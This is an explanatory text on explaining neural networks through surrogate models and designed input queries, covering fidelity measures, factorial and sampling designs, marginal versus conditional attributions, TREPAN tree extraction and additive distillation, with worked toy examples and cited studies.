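# Explaining neural networks with surrogate models and controlled input experiments

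## Studying a neural network from its inputs and outputs

A trained neural network is a mathematical function that takes a list of numbers as input and returns one or more numbers as output. A bank, for example, can train one on records of past loans by adjusting the network until its outputs match the outcomes of those loans as closely as possible. The trained network then takes a new applicant's income, amount requested, existing debts and years in their current job, and returns an estimate of the probability of default. A hospital can do the same with age, blood pressure and laboratory results to estimate a patient's risk.

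The network's estimate comes without an explanation of what it depends on. One way to find out is to choose inputs, record the outputs, and build a simpler description of the network from these pairs. We call the network under study the target network, or f, and each input together with its output a query.

Inspecting a neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, is of limited help in explaining its output. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function (a common one replaces every negative sum with zero) and sends the result to the next layer of units. As Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020) point out in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, an analyst can read each weight in a linear model as the effect of one input, because the model is a single weighted sum. This doesn't work in a neural network,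 because an input reaches the output along many routes, and each route's contribution depends on the other inputs. Even a network with 20 inputs, two layers of 100 units and one output, which is tiny by present standards, has 12,100 weights, and no single weight gives the effect of an input such as income.

This is why such a model is called a black box, although its workings need not be secret. In *Position Paper*, Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023) use the term even for models whose workings are visible but too complex to understand. Sometimes the workings are also secret, for instance when the bank has bought its model from a vendor that provides only the outputs. Methods that need only queries work in both situations. They also work on any other kind of predictive model, which is why researchers call them model-agnostic.

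### What queries can show

Using only queries, an analyst can raise an applicant's income, hold everything else fixed, and see how far the estimate moves. The analyst can also test hypothetical applicants. For some purposes, this is exactly the information needed. Vaughan, Sudjianto and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo (2018) write in *Explainable Neural Networks based on Additive Index Models* that regulators require the relationships between inputs and output to agree with business knowledge.

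Queries do not reveal the internal steps by which f arrives at an output. Their results are also evidence about the network, not about borrowers or patients. Molnar and his co-authors give the example of a model that predicts tomorrow's weather from whether the ground is wet. Wet ground is a useful input because it carries information about today's weather, but watering the lawn would change only the forecast, not the weather.

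A metamodel is a simpler description of f that an analyst builds from queries alone. One kind is a surrogate, an interpretable model g that the analyst trains to reproduce the outputs of f, such as a short decision tree or a weighted sum of a few inputs. Another kind is a set of summary characteristics, which are curves or numbers computed from the queries, such as the average change in estimated risk per extra year of age. Unlike a surrogate, summary characteristics cannot make predictions in place of f. An attribution is a number that gives one input's share of a prediction or its effect on that prediction. Engineers often treat "metamodel", "surrogate", "emulator" and "response surface" as synonyms, while Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, classify building surrogates as "model induction".

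All of these methods are post-hoc, meaning the analyst applies them after training and leaves f unchanged. A global metamodel covers all inputs of interest, such as every applicant the bank is likely to see, while a local one covers inputs near a single case, such as one applicant the bank turned down. The two can disagree without either being wrong, since extra income might barely change the estimate for most applicants but change it a lot for this one.

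*Learning from learning machines* (2021) describes a surrogate as "a model of a model" and illustrates the idea with rectangles. A random forest, which averages the answers of many decision trees, learns to predict a rectangle's area from the lengths of its two sides. A surrogate that captures the rule "multiply the sides" should predict area far better than the forest on rectangles unlike those in the training data. This makes the surrogate useful for learning geometry but a poor explanation of the forest on those rectangles, because it doesn't reproduce the forest's errors.

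Analysts therefore measure fidelity, which is how closely g matches f on a stated set of inputs. The usual measure is R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(f(x) − g(x))² / Σ(f(x) − m)²

The sums run over the inputs in the set, and m is the average output of f on them. An R² of 1 means that g reproduces every output. An R² of 0 means that g does no better than a constant output of m, and a negative R² means that it does worse. R² measures agreement with the network's outputs, not with the true values. *Faithful to What?* (2025) reports a linear surrogate of a network for medical insurance costs that agreed closely with the network (a score of 0.9186) but underperformed at predicting the costs themselves. High fidelity is also evidence, but not proof, that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it is right about what the output of f depends on.

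### From slow simulations to neural networks

Metamodels began as a way to save computer time. In the 1970s, management scientists who simulated queues, inventories and similar systems wanted to know how strongly a result depended on each assumption. Blanning (1974), in *The Sources and Uses of Sensitivity Information*, observed that finding this out usually took many runs with slightly different inputs, which could be very expensive. He discussed using an approximation to the simulation instead, which he called the metamodel. Kleijnen (1975), in *A Comment on Blanning's “Metamodel for Sensitivity Analysis”*, supplied statistical tools for the idea and proposed linear regression as the approximation. *Tutorial*, a later survey of the method by Barton (2022), credits Blanning with the term and the concept and Kleijnen with making them popular, but also cites a formal description of the process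 from 1966.

Barton's example is a queue with one server. He simulates 5,000 customers at each of six mean service times between 0.7 and 0.95, three runs each, with one customer arriving per unit of time on average. A straight line fitted to the average waiting times is −44.19 + 61.42x, where x is the mean service time. The line correctly predicts longer waits when service is slower, but at x = 0.7 it gives a wait of about −1.2, which is impossible. A curve with a squared term fits better. Adding a cubed term brings the curve closer to the data overall, but over part of the range it wrongly predicts shorter waits as service gets slower.

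Physicists and engineers had the same difficulty with larger programs. *Computer Experiments* (Koehler and Owen, 1996) lists simulations of airflow over a wing, burning gases, metal under stress and nuclear reactor safety. A single run can take several hours, according to the statisticians Schonlau and Welch. *Design and Analysis of Computer Experiments* (Sacks, Welch and colleagues, 1989) gave the subject a statistical basis. It describes a computer experiment as a number of runs of a program with various inputs, often used to fit a faster predictor to the results. Such programs are often deterministic, so repeating a run with the same inputs adds no information, and the differences between predictor and program are not measurement noise. The bank's network is also deterministic, so it gives the same applicant the same estimate every time. Sacks and his co-authors treated the unknown output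 as one realisation of a random process, which let them estimate the uncertainty of each prediction.

Querying a network is fast, since an ordinary computer can run a loan model on thousands of applicants in a second. But networks often have many inputs, and even thirty inputs with two possible values each allow more than a billion combinations.

The inputs also tend to be correlated. An engineer can usually set the length and thickness of a simulated wing separately, while in loan records large incomes and large loans occur together. The network will return an estimate for an applicant with a tiny income and an enormous loan, but its training data contained no such cases. Molnar and his co-authors warn that explanations built on such combinations can mislead. But an analyst who queries only recorded cases gives up much of the control that makes an experiment informative. According to Vaughan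 and colleagues, a main difference from computer experiments is that simulation analysts can design the inputs to suit the question, whereas analysts of machine-learning models often have only observational data.

The purpose of surrogates has also partly shifted. Kleijnen already wanted to know which inputs mattered, and *A Methodology for Fitting and Validating Metamodels in Simulation* (1997) lists understanding first among four goals, ahead of prediction. But an engineer who mainly needs speed can use a surrogate that nobody understands, and *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) lists neural networks among the common surrogates. In *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) distinguish the engineer's surrogate, a fast emulator, from the simplified interpretable proxy of explainable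 machine learning. Only the proxy is useful for explaining a network, and an analyst may accept a looser fit to get one that people can understand.

Machine learning researchers used less of this earlier work than they could have. Scholbeck and colleagues argue that explaining a model is a form of sensitivity analysis, the general study of how inputs influence outputs, and that the two fields developed largely separately. One of their examples is the partial dependence curve, which shows a model's average output at each value of one input. Machine learning researchers redeveloped this approach, whose roots Scholbeck and colleagues trace to a 1948 paper by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding.

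### A test function

Real networks are too large to check by hand, so a small function can take their place:

f(x1, x2) = x1 + 2·x1·x2

Each input is either +1 or −1. Barton recommends this coding for simulations as well, with −1 for the lowest value of an input and +1 for the highest, because it makes the coefficients comparable. An analyst who has only queries does not see the formula. Four queries give everything there is to see:

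| x1 | x2 | Output of f |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | −3 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 |

Changing x2 from −1 to 1 raises the output by 4 when x1 is 1 and lowers it by 4 when x1 is −1. If f were a medical risk score and x2 marked whether a patient takes a drug, the drug would have no single effect on the score, because it would raise the score in one group of patients and lower it by the same amount in the other.

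This is an interaction, a part of the output that depends on two or more inputs jointly and that no sum of separate effects can express. In any sum a(x1) + b(x2), changing x2 from −1 to 1 adds b(1) − b(−1), whatever x1 is. Here that difference would have to equal both 4 and −4, which is impossible. The closest such sum, by squared error, is g = x1. It misses each of the four outputs by 2, so the squared errors add up to 16. The outputs average 0 and their squares add up to 20, so R² = 1 − 16/20 = 0.2. A surrogate without interactions would therefore leave out x2, even though changing x2 changes the output in every row of the table.

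The table also shows how little weights can settle. Write max(0, z) for a unit that replaces a negative sum z with zero. Two small networks, each with three such units, return exactly these four outputs:

- Network A: max(0, x1 + 1) + 2·max(0, x1 + x2) + 2·max(0, −x1 − x2) − 3
- Network B: max(0, x1 + 1) − 2·max(0, x1 − x2) − 2·max(0, x2 − x1) + 1

In both networks, x2 enters only through the second and third units. Network A gives those units a weight of +2 in the final sum, and network B gives them −2. On these four inputs, x2 has the same effect in both networks, although someone comparing the weights would expect opposite effects.

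### The procedure in four steps

In *Sampling, Intervention, Prediction, Aggregation*, Scholbeck, Molnar and colleagues (2019) find the same stages in a range of model-agnostic methods: draw some cases, change their values, run the model, and combine the results. They count training a surrogate as a way of combining results, because it condenses data into a function. Their scheme ends there, but work on simulation adds a check. In Barton's process, if validation fails, the analyst goes back, usually to the choice of metamodel. Combining the two approaches gives four steps.

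1. Choose the inputs. The rule for choosing them is the input design, and it fixes which inputs vary, which stay constant and which combinations are allowed. For the test function the design can simply include all four combinations. With thirty inputs it has to be selective.

2. Query the target network. Run f on each chosen input and record the output. This step needs no access to the weights and no knowledge of the right answers.

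3. Fit or summarise. Train a surrogate on the recorded pairs, or compute a curve or a score from them. With the four rows of the table and a surrogate of the form a + b·x1 + c·x2 + d·x1·x2, least squares gives a = 0, b = 1, c = 0 and d = 2, which is the test function itself.

4. Check. Compare the metamodel with f on inputs that played no part in the fitting, and go back to an earlier step if the match is poor. The surrogate from step 3 has an R² of 1 for network A and for network B on the four inputs. At x1 = 0, x2 = 0 it predicts 0, while network A returns −2 and network B returns 2. If the inputs are yes-or-no facts, such as whether a patient takes a drug, that point does not exist and the surrogate is exact. If they are incomes and loan amounts on a scale from −1 to 1, the point is an applicant in the middle of both ranges, and the surrogate is wrong about both networks.

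## Choosing the inputs to test

The choice of inputs limits what an analyst can learn from a metamodel, because the analyst cannot distinguish two networks that return the same outputs on every tested input, however much they differ on other inputs.

The simplest design is to run recorded cases through the network again, such as the bank's thousands of past applications. These inputs are all realistic, and a surrogate's fidelity on them is a fair guide to its fidelity on similar applicants. But the analyst cannot control which combinations of input values occur.

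Suppose the records for the test function contain only cases in which x1 = x2. The analyst then sees two of the four rows, an output of 3 at (1, 1) and an output of 1 at (−1, −1). The surrogate 2 + x1 reproduces both exactly but is wrong by 4 on each of the two unseen inputs. It predicts 3 at (1, −1), where f returns −1, and 1 at (−1, 1), where f returns −3. The surrogate 2 + x2 fits the records equally well, so the analyst can't tell from them which input matters. Both surrogates also lack the interaction term, because x1·x2 is always 1 when x1 = x2, which turns 2·x1·x2 into the constant 2.

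A million such records would only repeat the same two rows. Even if one record in a hundred breaks the pattern, with the exceptions split evenly between the two missing combinations, 2 + x1 has an R² of 0.86 and 2 + x2 has an R² of 0.83. Both look like decent surrogates, although they use different inputs.

### Changing one input at a time

To separate the inputs' effects, the analyst has to create cases that the records lack. A common way is to pick a baseline case, change one input, change it back, and move on to the next. With ten two-valued inputs, this takes 11 queries. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) explain in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* that this method is appealing because any change in the output must come from the one input that was changed.

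However, the result holds only at the baseline. Starting from (−1, −1), where the test function f returns 1, raising x1 lowers the output by 2 and raising x2 lowers it by 4. Adding both changes to the starting value gives a prediction of −5 for (1, 1), but f returns 3 there. Starting from (1, 1), lowering x1 reduces the output by 6 and lowering x2 reduces it by 4, so both inputs now seem to push the output up. If the inputs can also take values in between and the baseline is the midpoint (0, 0), changing x2 alone has no effect, because the formula multiplies x2 by x1, which is zero.

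Saltelli and his co-authors also use geometry to show that changing one input at a time explores little of the input space when there are many inputs. If the possible inputs form a cube with the baseline at its centre, these changes can reach the middle of each face but never a corner, so all the queries lie within the largest sphere that fits inside the cube. That sphere fills about half of the cube in three dimensions but only 0.25 percent in ten. *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model* (2025), which studies a battery model, calls even this a very generous upper bound on the share explored, since the queries lie on a few lines inside the sphere.

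*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) still recommends the method as a starting point when there are many parameters and little time, but warns that it can't reveal an advantage that requires a particular combination of two factors.

### Full and fractional factorial designs

A full factorial design tests every combination of input values. Ten two-valued inputs need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 queries, and ten three-valued inputs need 3¹⁰ = 59,049, but the analyst can compute each effect from all the queries. For the test function, the output averages 1 when x1 = 1 and −1 when x1 = −1, a difference of 2. For x2, both averages are 0. To measure the interaction, the analyst groups the rows by x1·x2. The output averages 2 when x1·x2 = 1 and −2 when x1·x2 = −1, a difference of 4, so x2 matters even though its average effect is zero.

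The bank's network can process all 1,024 combinations of ten two-valued inputs in about a second, so there is little reason to test fewer. With thirty inputs, or a target that takes minutes per query, the analyst needs a fractional factorial design, which tests a structured subset of the combinations.

*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) used a fractional factorial design to study five optional ingredients in the training of small language models. The ingredients are training choices rather than inputs to a trained network, but the arithmetic is the same. The study coded each ingredient as +1 or −1 and trained models for only the 16 of 32 combinations in which the product of all five codes is +1. In these combinations, the product of any two codes equals the product of the other three. An effect that requires three particular ingredients together is therefore confounded with an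 interaction between the other two, meaning that the results can't distinguish them.

Testing a smaller fraction of the possible input combinations confounds more effects with one another. *Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025) describes an experiment on the stability of a chemical product that covered four factors in eight runs. The design separates the effect of each factor from all pairwise interactions, but it can't distinguish an interaction between acid and catalyst concentration from one between temperature and monomer concentration.

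*Creating clear designs* lists how many runs a standard fraction needs to separate all single effects and all pairwise interactions. For two-valued inputs, the counts compare as follows:

| Design | Queries for 10 inputs | Queries for 30 inputs | Interactions it can separate |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| One at a time | 11 | 31 | None |
| Fractional factorial | 128 | 1,024 | Pairs, if larger interactions are negligible |
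| Full factorial | 1,024 | 1,073,741,824 | All |

Neural networks may not meet the condition in the table's last column, that larger interactions are negligible, because nothing in their construction rules such interactions out. In the 16-run design above, for example, a network that returned x3·x4·x5 would give the same output in every run as one that returned x1·x2.

The records with x1 = x2 form a fractional design containing only two of the four input combinations, those where x1·x2 = 1. A statistician studying two inputs would not choose this design, but these can be the only combinations present in correlated data.

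### Covering a range, and an aircraft example

Two-valued designs query only the corners of the input space, so they cannot distinguish networks A and B, which agree at all four corners but differ by 4 at the midpoint. For inputs on a scale, a common alternative is Latin hypercube sampling. For 100 queries, the analyst cuts each input's range into 100 equal slices and combines the slices at random, using every slice of every input exactly once. Each input then takes 100 different values, however many inputs there are. But the method does not guarantee good coverage of combinations of inputs. With only two queries, x1 and x2 always either rise together or move in opposite directions, the same problem as with the x1 = x2 records.

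*Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* combines this kind of design with explanation methods. Its main case study explains a simulator of a hybrid-electric airliner, not a neural network. The simulator takes ten numerical inputs, such as wing sweep angle, and two categorical inputs, electric architecture (17 options) and engine layout (two options). It returns the mass of fuel for a flight, and each run takes two to five minutes. With only two values per numerical input, a full factorial design would need 34,816 runs, which would take between 48 and 121 days.

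The team ran a Latin hypercube of 1,000 points in about two days. They fitted a surrogate to 300 of the runs and checked it on the other 700, where its root-mean-square error was 1.42 percent. They computed effect curves and attributions from the surrogate. The fan pressure ratio and the wing sweep had the most influence, while four other inputs together contributed less than 1 percent. Fuel mass fell as the sweep increased to about 30 degrees and then rose. A design with only two sweep angles could not have located this turning point. The two inputs also interacted, since the pressure ratio had a stronger effect at small sweep angles.

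The architectures use nine different numbers of motors and three different numbers of generators, which would allow 27 combinations. The team kept only the 17 they considered feasible, because some electrical connections would be unsafe.

Repeating queries can also be worthwhile if the target behaves randomly. In the second case study, a simulation of residential segregation, the team ran each of 200 settings five times. In 16 of the settings, some runs reached a stable state and others did not.

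### Adaptive querying

An analyst can also use earlier answers to choose new queries. The aircraft surrogate estimates its own uncertainty, which was notably high for five of the 17 architectures. The team concluded that the 300 runs included too few examples of these five and proposed querying them in the next round. Two of them, architectures 10 and 15, also seemed the best for saving fuel, so extra runs on those two would be particularly useful. TREPAN, an early method for extracting decision trees from networks, similarly generates new queries where a branch of the tree has too few recorded cases.

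Another approach is to query inputs where plausible surrogates disagree. On the records where x1 = x2, the surrogates 2 + x1 and 2 + x2 fit equally well, but at (1, −1) they predict 3 and 1. Querying f there returns −1, which rules out both. The surrogate 2 − x1 + 2·x2 fits all three cases exactly, so an analyst who considers only surrogates without interactions has no disagreement left to prompt a fourth query. But at the remaining combination, (−1, 1), this surrogate predicts 5, while f returns −3.

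### Perturbing a case and masking its parts

For a local metamodel, the analyst can take one case, such as a rejected applicant, and make many random changes to it, perhaps with constraints so that an applicant's age never falls. The size of the changes matters. If d1 and d2 are the changes to the two inputs of the test function, its output near (1, 1) is

3 + 3·d1 + 2·d2 + 2·d1·d2

With changes of at most 0.1, the last term is at most 0.02 in size, so a weighted sum of d1 and d2 describes f almost perfectly. With changes of up to 1, that term can reach 2. Small changes therefore give a simple description, but it covers few cases. Near (1, −1) the coefficient of d1 is −1 instead of 3, so the description doesn't carry over to other cases.

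Changing inputs one by one rarely makes sense for images and text, since a single pixel means little. Instead, analysts often cover patches of an image or delete words from a text, so that each patch or word becomes an input that is either present or absent. Fifty patches allow more than 10¹⁵ combinations, so analysts usually query a random sample. Removing one part at a time would again miss interactions. If either of two words is enough for a network to rate a film review as positive, deleting only one doesn't change the rating, so both seem irrelevant until the analyst deletes them together.

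The analyst also has to decide how to represent an absent part of an image. The network may respond differently to a grey square, a blurred patch and a patch in the image's average colour.

In *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, Sarkar (2026) instead generates complete images and varies properties of the scene. In one experiment, Sarkar trained a network to recognise shapes from 30,000 images with two planted faults: each shape always appeared at particular horizontal positions, and only a few of 40 orientations occurred. Sarkar then analysed the network's errors on 5,000 images that varied more widely and detected both faults. The analysis also found significant effects of size and vertical position, although Sarkar had planted no faults in those properties. Further training on images aimed at the two faults raised accuracy from 49.9 to 79.0 percent, but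 images drawn at random from the full range raised it to 82.4 percent, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the method finds faults than that it helps repair them. The analysis examined each property separately, and Sarkar acknowledges that studying interactions may require larger designs.

### Isolating an input or staying realistic

Varying one of two correlated inputs while holding the other fixed produces cases like a tiny income with an enormous loan. Training does little to constrain the network's output on such cases, so the output is extrapolation. Sometimes the new case is impossible. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) gives the example of a model with three inputs, where the third is the product of the first two. Changing the third input alone always produces a case that cannot occur.

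In *Accumulated Aggregated D-Optimal Designs for Estimating Main Effects in Black-Box Models*, Chang and Chang (2025) measured how dependence between inputs affects the accuracy of effect curves. They treat estimating these curves as a design problem, in which existing methods differ only in where they query the model. They generated data from known functions, trained a model that predicts from the nearest training cases, and computed partial dependence curves, which combine each value of one input with the recorded values of all the others. For one function with four inputs, the average error of the curves was 0.36 when the inputs were independent and 1.90 when they were highly dependent. For another function, the curve showed a clear trend for an input that had no effect on the data.

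These errors concern the function behind the data and may not be errors about the model. A nearest-neighbour model uses every input to measure how near cases are, so it can depend on an input that is irrelevant in reality. Chang and Chang's own method queries the corners of a small cube around each recorded case, and it reduced the error under high dependence to 1.52. The number of queries doubles with every added input and exceeds a million per case with 20 inputs. Accumulated local effects, an older type of curve, also stay near the recorded cases but need only two queries for each.

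Analysts have two main ways to fill in the other inputs when they fix one. Marginal sampling draws them from the records as a whole, whether or not they fit the fixed value. Permutation importance, which shuffles one input among the recorded cases, breaks correlations in the same way. Conditional sampling draws them only from cases that go with the fixed value. If the records for the test function contain (1, 1) and (−1, −1) equally often, the average outputs are:

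| Sampling | x1 = 1 | x1 = −1 | x2 = 1 | x2 = −1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Marginal | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Conditional sampling tests only combinations of inputs that appear in the records, and it gives x1 and x2 identical results. It would do the same for a network that returned 2 + x1 and ignored x2. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows this with health survey data on 25,535 people, using a linear model trained to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Conditional attributions credited body mass index, which the model did not use, because it correlates with inputs the model did use. Chen and colleagues point out that this could help reveal a model that relies indirectly on a sensitive characteristic. Conditional sampling also requires an estimate of how the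 inputs vary together, which is generally hard to obtain. Chen and colleagues assumed a normal distribution.

Marginal sampling gives no credit to an input that the network ignores, but its results depend on extrapolation. The test function and a network that returns 2 + x2 agree on every record, yet marginal sampling finds an average effect only for x1 in the test function and only for x2 in the other network. Each result is correct, but they differ only because marginal sampling includes cases that never occur. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) also shows that someone can drastically change a model's marginal attributions by making it respond differently to artificial inputs than to real ones.

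Researchers have disagreed about whether to use the marginal or the conditional approach. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the marginal approach for almost all purposes, because the conditional approach confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional approach for risk management, because the marginal approach's unrealistic queries can produce implausibly large attributions. The two approaches give the same results only when the inputs are independent.

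Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between marginal and conditional attributions depends on the question, and they tested this on two problems. For a model of loan default, they replaced each applicant's inputs with average values, starting with the input that had the highest attribution. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the marginal attributions, as expected, because changing an input that the model doesn't use can't change its prediction. They also simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. There the conditional attributions identified more of the 40, because they also assigned importance to genes that the model had left out in favour of correlated ones. Marginal attributions therefore suit a bank that has to explain its network's decision, while conditional attributions suit a biologist looking for genes to study.

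One compromise is to break the correlation but allow only queries close to the data. In tests in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, this made attributions less sensitive to the model's behaviour far from the data, and they stayed closer to the marginal values than conditional attributions did. It works only if the inputs can vary separately while staying close to the data. For example, when every record has x1 = x2 and each input is either +1 or −1, the only realistic queries are (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), which the analyst already has.

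## Surrogates for the whole network: trees, rules and formulas

Once the analyst has chosen the inputs and recorded the network's outputs, the next task is to fit a surrogate that covers the whole input design. Most methods solve some version of the same problem. Among models that people can read, such as short decision trees, they look for the g that minimises

(1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), g(xᵢ)) + λ·C(g)

The sum runs over the n queries. L is the loss, usually the squared difference between the two outputs. C(g) is the complexity of the surrogate, for example its number of leaves, and λ sets how much extra error the analyst will accept for a simpler surrogate. Because the loss is an average over the queries, g fits best where the queries are most frequent.

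For the four outputs of the test function, the best linear surrogate was x1, with an R² of 0.2. A decision tree asks a question at each branching point, or node, and predicts a constant at each endpoint, or leaf. The best constant is the average output of the queries that reach the leaf. A tree that asks only about x1 therefore predicts 1 and −1, exactly like the linear surrogate. A tree that asks only about x2 predicts 0 in both leaves. Asking about x2 after x1 improves the fit quickly:

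| Leaves | Questions | Mean squared error | R² |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | None | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | x1 | 4 | 0.2 |
| 3 | x1, then x2 if x1 = 1 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 4 | x1, then x2 in both branches | 0 | 1.0 |

Suppose each leaf adds a penalty of 1.5. The four-leaf tree then totals 6 and the single leaf 6.5, so the larger tree is better. But standard tree-building algorithms are greedy, meaning they add the split that looks best at that moment. The first split raises the total from 6.5 to 7, so an algorithm that accepts only improvements would stop at a single leaf. Interactions often cause this difficulty, because the first split may help little until the tree makes the second.

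### TREPAN: extracting a tree with new queries

Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995) describes TREPAN, an algorithm that extracts a decision tree from a network that classifies cases. TREPAN uses the network as an oracle, which means it can make up any case and get the network's classification of it.

1. Label the cases. TREPAN runs the training cases through the network and replaces their true classes with the network's answers. All the cases start at a single node.

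2. Pick a node to expand. TREPAN multiplies the share of cases that reach each node by the share of those cases on which the tree disagrees with the network. A node that receives 40 percent of cases and disagrees on a tenth of them scores 0.04. A node that receives 10 percent and disagrees on half scores 0.05, so TREPAN expands it first. This is called best-first growth.

3. Generate more cases. An ordinary tree algorithm runs short of data as the tree grows, because each split divides the remaining cases. TREPAN considers at least 1,000 cases before every split. If too few training cases reach the node, it makes up new ones that satisfy all the conditions on the path to the node and asks the network to classify them.

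4. Choose a split. TREPAN finds the best single condition, then tries adding further conditions one at a time. The result is an m-of-n split, which a case passes if it meets at least m of n conditions.

5. Decide where to stop. A node becomes a leaf when further queries leave less than a 5 percent probability that its most common class covers under 95 percent of cases. The analyst can also limit the size of the tree, and Craven and Shavlik allowed at most 15 internal nodes, the nodes that ask a question.

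A bank's network might reject applicants who meet at least two of three conditions: a low income, large debts and less than a year in their current job. TREPAN can express this rule as one 2-of-3 split, whereas a tree with one condition per node needs five nodes. Such splits can also help with interactions. Suppose a network approves applicants when the test function's output is positive, which happens at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). A split on either input alone leaves one approval and one rejection on each side, so it doesn't help separate them. The split "both x1 = 1 and x2 = 1" isolates one of the approvals, so the search can make progress with its first split.

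When TREPAN makes up a case, it draws each input separately from that input's distribution in the training data, subject to the conditions on the path. Like marginal sampling, this ignores correlations between the inputs, so some of the new cases may be unrealistic.

Craven and Shavlik tested the algorithm on networks for diagnosing heart disease, recognising two kinds of DNA sequence and predicting the party of members of the US Congress from their votes. For comparison, they trained ordinary trees directly on the data with C4.5. Fidelity here is the percentage of test cases on which the extracted tree and the network choose the same class.

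| Data set | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | C4.5 internal nodes | TREPAN internal nodes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

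The extracted trees predicted the true classes better than the trees trained on the data, although the difference was not statistically significant for promoters. Node counts understate the complexity of TREPAN's trees because one m-of-n node can contain several conditions. If every condition is counted, TREPAN's promoter trees had 23.8 conditions and C4.5's had 11.2, but TREPAN's protein-coding trees had 36 and C4.5's had 155.

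On the two DNA tasks, the tree disagreed with the network more often than the network was wrong. On protein-coding DNA, for example, the network misclassified 5.9 percent of cases, while the tree differed from it on 7.6 percent. Such a tree summarizes the network's usual behavior fairly well but is a poor guide to its mistakes. The networks were also small, with one hidden layer of at most 40 units.

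### When the training data are missing

TREPAN uses the training data to generate realistic inputs. If a bank can't share its clients' records, an outside analyst has to guess what the inputs look like. In *Explaining neural networks without access to training data*, Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues (2024) trained a network to predict credit card defaults, queried it on 10,000 artificial clients and fitted a tree to its predictions. The tree agreed with the network on 82.7 percent of the artificial clients but on only 25.3 percent of real ones. The tree's first split tested whether a past payment had exceeded 373,000, which was true of only 6 of the 30,000 real clients, and the tree predicted that almost all the others would default.

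An analyst without the real records would see only the 82.7 percent figure. More queries might not help, since Marton and colleagues found that using more than 10,000 did not raise fidelity in their tests.

Their alternative is a second neural network, the I-Net, which takes the weights of the target network as input and returns a decision tree. For each node, it outputs which input to split on and at what value, and for each leaf, a class probability. To train the I-Net, they generated many artificial data sets, drawing the inputs from five families of probability distributions, and trained a network on each. The I-Net then learned to turn each network's weights into a tree that agreed with that network on the data that network was trained on. Once trained, the I-Net can produce a tree for a new network without any data or queries.

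On eight real data sets, the I-Net's trees averaged 86.2 percent fidelity, while trees fitted to artificial queries averaged 73.2 percent with the best of three ways of generating the queries. The I-Net did best on six of the eight, but on heart disease it reached only 73.3 percent, compared with 85.7 percent for uniformly random queries. The credit card tree was also an unlucky case, since the same way of generating queries averaged 69.2 percent on that data set over ten trials. Uniformly random queries averaged 74.8 percent there, one point below the I-Net.

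An I-Net takes a network's weights as input, so its trees are not metamodels in the sense used here, and an analyst can't use an I-Net on a network whose weights the vendor keeps secret.

The trials also show how unstable extracted trees can be. On a set of housing loans, the fidelity of trees for the same network varied with the distribution of the artificial inputs, averaging 77.1 percent with a standard deviation of 24.4 points. Trees can differ even when their fidelity is identical. For the network that approves applicants at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), a tree can test either x1 or x2 first and be exact. In a random sample of queries, one of the two will look slightly better by chance, and this determines the first test and the layout of everything below it. The input at the top of a tree is therefore not necessarily the most important one.

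### Additive surrogates and audits

An additive surrogate has no first question, because it gives each input its own curve and adds the results:

g(x) = h₀ + Σ hᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ hᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here h₀ is a constant, each hᵢ is a curve for one input, and each hᵢⱼ is a surface for a pair of inputs, so readers can plot every part. For the test function, h₁ is x1, h₂ is zero and h₁₂ is 2·x1·x2, and together they reproduce f exactly. Without the pair term, R² falls back to 0.2.

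Analysts often fit such surrogates by distillation, training a simple "student" model to copy the outputs of a complex "teacher". Tan, Caruana and colleagues apply this method to neural networks in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* (2018) and argue that curves are more expressive than attributions. A curve can show, for instance, that the estimated risk is flat up to the age of 60 and then climbs steeply, whereas a single number can show only the size of age's effect and perhaps its direction.

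Tan, Caruana and colleagues used additive surrogates in an earlier paper, *Distill-and-Compare* (2017), to audit risk scores that they couldn't query. They had only records of past cases, each with a score and the eventual outcome. They trained two additive models on the same inputs, one to predict the score and the other to predict the outcome. The first model describes the score, and differences between the two suggest where the score departs from actual outcomes, for example by rating a group as riskier than its outcomes justify.

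They first checked the method on scores whose workings they partly knew. One was a published formula for the chance that a person stopped by the New York police has a weapon. It gives three points for a suspicious object, one for signs of criminal activity and one for a bulge in the clothing. The surrogate recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1 and gave the other inputs no weight. This was an easy test because the formula is itself additive. A Chicago police score was harder because its formula was unknown. The police said it used eight of the 16 inputs in the data. The surrogate gave importance to those eight and none to the others, which included race and sex.

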